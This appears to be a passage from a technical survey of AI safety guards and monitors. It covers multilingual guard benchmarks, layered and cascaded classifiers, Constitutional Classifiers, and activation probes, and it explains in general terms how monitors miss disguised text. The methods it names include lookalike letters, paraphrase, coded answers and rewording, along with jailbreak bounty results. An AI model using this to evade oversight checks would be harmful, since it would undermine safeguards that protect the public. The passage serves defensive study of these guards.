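| Form | Unsafe prompts let through | Safe prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bangla | 6.2% | 33.3% |
| Romanized Bangla | 6.2% | 33.3% |
| Banglish | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Bangla script with English nouns | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Misspelled Bangla | 0% | 46.7% |
| Dialect | 0% | 73.3% |

Dialect speakers fared worst. The guard blocked every unsafe dialect prompt, but it also blocked nearly three quarters of the harmless ones. The subject matter of the dialect prompts may have caused some of these false alarms, because they came from a hate-speech dataset, while the other five forms were versions of one shared set of prompts.

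The differences between the other forms are too small to rank them. Hassan and Hossain describe a test set of 354 prompts, but these percentages fit 16 unsafe and 15 safe prompts per form. If so, 12.5% would be two prompts and 6.2% would be one.

The equal results for standard and romanized Bangla are encouraging but probably too optimistic. The same fixed rules romanized both the training and the test prompts, whereas people spell romanized Bangla in many different ways. The guard also takes each prompt's language form and script as input. The benchmark supplies these labels, but a product would have to detect them and could get them wrong.

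Some labels in the benchmark are also questionable. One "unsafe" example asks what protection the system has against prompt leaking, an attack that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. This is a reasonable security question, but the benchmark records a miss when a guard allows it. The miss rates for Qwen3Guard and Nemotron may therefore be too high.

The same caution applies to the main models' results. The scoring program counted any reply without a familiar refusal phrase as compliance, and by that measure Claude Opus 4.8 without a guard complied with 93.8% of the unsafe prompts. Many of its replies were also cut off at 128 tokens, possibly before a refusal appeared. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude gave harmful help.

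### Local data for Singlish

Tan and colleagues built LionGuard 2, which Singapore's government uses to screen text in its AI applications. An OpenAI model converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier with only 850,000 parameters uses those numbers to label the message. The training set has 26,207 texts, more than three quarters of them comments from Singaporean forums. It contains Chinese and Malay only where they occur naturally in Singlish, so the guard relies on transfer to label messages entirely in those languages.

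On RabakBench, a test of harmful and harmless Singaporean text, LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88.1 in Singlish, compared with 64.0 for OpenAI's moderation service and 60.6 for Llama Guard 4. It scored 87.8 and 78.4 on the Chinese and Malay versions, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. Most of this advantage came from local training data. The same classifier averaged 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets and 81.5 when trained on both.

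LionGuard 2 did much worse on Tamil. It scored 66.6 on the Tamil version of RabakBench, below Llama Guard 4's 73.0. Native speakers also wrote 108 Tamil test cases, of which 72 were unsafe. The guard classified 40.7% of all 108 correctly, whereas labeling every case unsafe would have scored 66.7%. Tan and colleagues report F1 and accuracy but not separate miss and false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether the guard mainly missed harmful Tamil or flagged harmless Tamil.

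Tan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by translating their Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil with GPT-4o-mini. Adding the translations to the Singlish data lowered F1 on the Tamil test from 50.9 to 23.1. They suspect that the translations lost the comments' toxicity or got their context wrong.

This seems to contradict PolyGuard, CultureGuard and SEALGuard, which all gained from translated data, but those projects translated mostly standard English, much of it plain requests to a chatbot. Singlish insults depend on slang and local references that a translator can easily lose. The three projects were also evaluated largely on translated tests, which share the style of the training data. Translated examples are therefore reasonable for training a guard on plainly worded requests in a new language, but for slang and mixed-language writing, the results from Singapore favor collecting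 text from people who write that way.

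## Combining guards, and what each added check costs

A canonicalizer can undo lookalike letters but not a paraphrase, and a translator can help a guard with Swahili but not with a private code, so developers run several checks on the same exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but a harmful text gets through only where the holes line up. Guards that are similar are more likely to miss the same texts, and each added guard increases computing time and false alarms.

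### What each layer can catch

| Layer | What it can catch | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized copy of the message | Lookalike letters, invisible characters, odd spacing | Paraphrase, translation, most codes |
| Translated copy | Plain requests in another language | Slang that the translator softens or misreads |
| Input guard | Any wording it has learned to interpret | Text that only the main model can decode |
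| Output guard | Harmful answers in plain text, however disguised the question | Disguised answers |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | Answers that make sense only beside the question | Disguises it can't decode even with both |
| Monitor on the main model's activations | Disguises that the main model has decoded | Harm that the model represents in an unfamiliar form |

The two copies don't judge anything themselves. They give a guard another chance to read the message.

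An output guard checks only the model's answer, so disguising the question doesn't affect it. If someone writes a request for a cocoa recipe in Cyrillic lookalikes and the model replies in ordinary English, the output guard receives an ordinary recipe. But if the user also gets the model to disguise its answer, the output guard has to check disguised text, just as the input guard does.

Disguising the answer makes the model less accurate, because it has to solve the problem and encode the solution at the same time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that disguised both question and answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. They find the large difference between the two worrying, since someone may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

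Some answers are readable but make sense only with the question. If a user's question defines "umbrella" as cocoa, an output guard reads "warm the milk and stir in the umbrella" without that definition. An exchange classifier reads the question and the answer together, so its input includes the definition.

An activation monitor, also called a probe, addresses cases where the main model can decode a text but the guard can't. A model that understands a disguised request well enough to answer it must have processed its meaning, and the monitor can check the model's activations for that meaning. But the monitor has to recognize it, which Balani and Panda's English-trained classifier often failed to do in Amharic.

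Other safeguards don't involve checking messages. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists monitoring, but also filtering the model's training data and controlling who gets access. Rewording a request can't elicit knowledge that filtering kept the model from acquiring.

### When two guards miss the same text

Suppose two guards each miss 20% of harmful texts, and the system blocks a text if either one flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same texts, the second guard adds nothing and the system still misses 20%. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

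P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

With both rates at 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure that independence would suggest.

Guards often make the same errors because they share training data. The guards that Bassani and Sanchez tested, for example, were largely trained on the same data. Two such guards are likely to fail on the same codes.

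The correlation also depends on how the attacker rewrites the message. Suppose a developer runs one guard on both the original message and a normalized copy. The two results may differ a great deal if the attacker uses lookalike letters. But if the attacker paraphrases the message in ordinary spelling, normalization leaves it unchanged, so the guard gives the same verdict twice and the second run is wasted. A correlation measured on a mixture of attacks can therefore be badly wrong for an attacker who uses only one kind.

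### How false alarms add up

If any one of several checks can block a message, each check is another chance to block a harmless one. Take four scans, of the original message, a normalized copy, a translated copy and the answer, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If the errors are independent, the share of safe exchanges that at least one scan flags is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴ = 1.985%

or nearly 2%. If all four scans err on the same exchanges, the share stays at 0.5%. Correlated errors are thus bad for catching attacks but good for keeping false alarms down.

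False alarms from added checks are unevenly distributed among users. An English message in plain spelling is usually identical to its normalized copy and needs no translation, so the extra scans can hardly change the verdict. A Russian or Persian message may differ from both its normalized and translated copies, and each altered version gives the guard another chance to flag it wrongly. The average false-alarm rate for a mostly English product can hide this difference.

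Harmful messages are rare, which makes small false-alarm rates expensive. At one harmful message in 10,000, a million messages contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 safe ones. If a share *p* of messages is harmful, the guard catches a share *d* of those and it flags a share *f* of the safe ones, then the harmful share of everything flagged is

pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

The table applies this to three hypothetical systems, assuming independent errors. Each single scan misses 20% of harmful messages and flags 0.5% of safe ones. In the two-stage system, the first check misses 2% of harmful messages and flags 5% of safe ones. The second check runs only on messages the first one flagged. Of those, it misses 20% of the harmful messages and flags 1% of the safe ones.

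| System | Harmful messages caught | Safe messages flagged | Harmful share of flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Four scans, any of which can block | Nearly 100 | About 19,850 | 0.5% |
| Two stages, both of which must flag | 78 | 500 | 13.5% |

The four scans catch almost every harmful message, but only one in 200 of the messages they flag is harmful. The two-stage cascade catches slightly fewer harmful messages than a single scan, with a tenth as many false alarms. A real cascade will do somewhat worse, because a harmless question about toxic chemicals is likely to trigger both stages.

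A cascade cannot recover what its first stage misses, so that stage has to flag generously. It can do so because a flag there only sends the text to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues describe this structure in OpenAI's safeguards for biology, where a fast classifier checks whether a text concerns biology and a second one, which needs more computation, then assesses it. Topic is easier to recognize than harm, but a rewriting that hides the topic would keep the text from reaching the better classifier.

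### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The 2025 system has an input classifier and an output classifier, both language models trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" lists in ordinary language what is forbidden, such as buying restricted chemicals, and what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes questions and answers for every category, and these become training examples.

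Sharma and colleagues then varied the examples while keeping their meaning, by translating them, paraphrasing them with a language model, and adding known techniques for getting past safeguards. They also added harmless text to limit false alarms. The multilingual guards were trained on translated examples too, but these examples also include deliberate disguises, used in combination. The input classifier was also trained to block attempts to agree on a code or otherwise make the answer unintelligible without the question, partly to protect the output classifier, which can't interpret such answers.

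The output classifier estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the score crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could get past a prototype guard. The 405 invited participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a domain. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One initially appeared to do so because an error in the software around the classifier let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

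The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, was more practical. Anthropic reports that in automated tests on attacks kept out of its training data, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

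### Reading the question and answer together

Further testing found weaknesses in a design that used one classifier to read the question and another to read the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single exchange classifier. It checks the question first, then reads the answer alongside the question, in batches of tokens as the model writes. The exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model reads the answers.

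A cascade offset the added compute. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, checks every exchange and passes on roughly 10%. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so the obvious way to save more was to reduce its compute to almost nothing.

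The final system screens traffic with a probe, which multiplies each token's activations by learned weights and adds up the results, much like the harmfulness score in research on refusals. By the paper's estimate, a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, which reduces compute to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what the earlier cascade used.

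The probe is trained to monitor an answer while the model is still writing it. During training, the researchers average its score over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't block the answer. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly. Training therefore gives the most weight to the tokens the probe already scores as most harmful, and doesn't penalize the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

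When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the second classifier 45%. This worked better than combining two text classifiers, and it uses less compute. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and the text classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. All had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference is probably due to the probe receiving different information.

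| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A "high-risk" attack is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody in the bounty program found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight.

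The reduction in computation is the best supported of these results. Anthropic's estimate that the final system adds about 1% is consistent with 3.5% of the original 23.7%, which is 0.8%. The refusal rate improved less than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 suggests. In their own measurements, the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran on real traffic without blocking anything. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals would be correct.

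The gain in robustness is plausible but is based on very few discovered attacks. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of yielding one or none. The guarded models, the questions and the payment terms also changed between tests. The bounty results don't establish an upper limit on what attackers can do, because experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

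### Activation monitors at Google and Reflection AI

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Because attacks are rare, they chose the probes' thresholds using a score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question counts less than a miss, since a product can tolerate a few such false alarms.

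Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of harmful requests placed in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt gives the score more chances to spike at random, and one of the other probes flagged 14% of the harmless long prompts.

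Rewording remained a problem. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short, direct requests, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash when instructed to act as a guard. After another model reworded the requests to make them indirect, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. The researchers checked that the reworded requests still drew harmful answers, so Gemini had evidently understood them. A probe trained on more direct requests can therefore miss a harmful paraphrase even when it has access to the activations of a model that understands it.

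Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies inputs it scores very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything and made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap. The researchers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

Reflection AI's monitor works on long sessions in which a model uses tools. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on the company's Beam model. The probe carries information forward from token to token, so earlier messages affect the current score. Each request, action or explanation in the training data has its own label, so the probe can learn to flag a harmful request and then stop flagging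 if the model refuses.

With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. Much of the probe's advantage was in locating the harm, since when the task was only to decide whether a session contained any, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. The probe had also trained on labels produced by the same process as the test's answer key, while Kimi K3 had only instructions. On real, harmless coding sessions, the probe had a higher false alarm rate, 0.56% against Kimi K3's 0.03%.

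Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that an automated attacker had carried out against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being caught fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The result is less reassuring when counted by goal, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one unflagged success. At least one successful attempt still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, down from 77. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't cover deliberate attempts to evade the probe.

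Running the probe on the same four graphics processors as the model reduced output by 4.8% at 64 simultaneous users and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20% because five processors were now doing the work of four.
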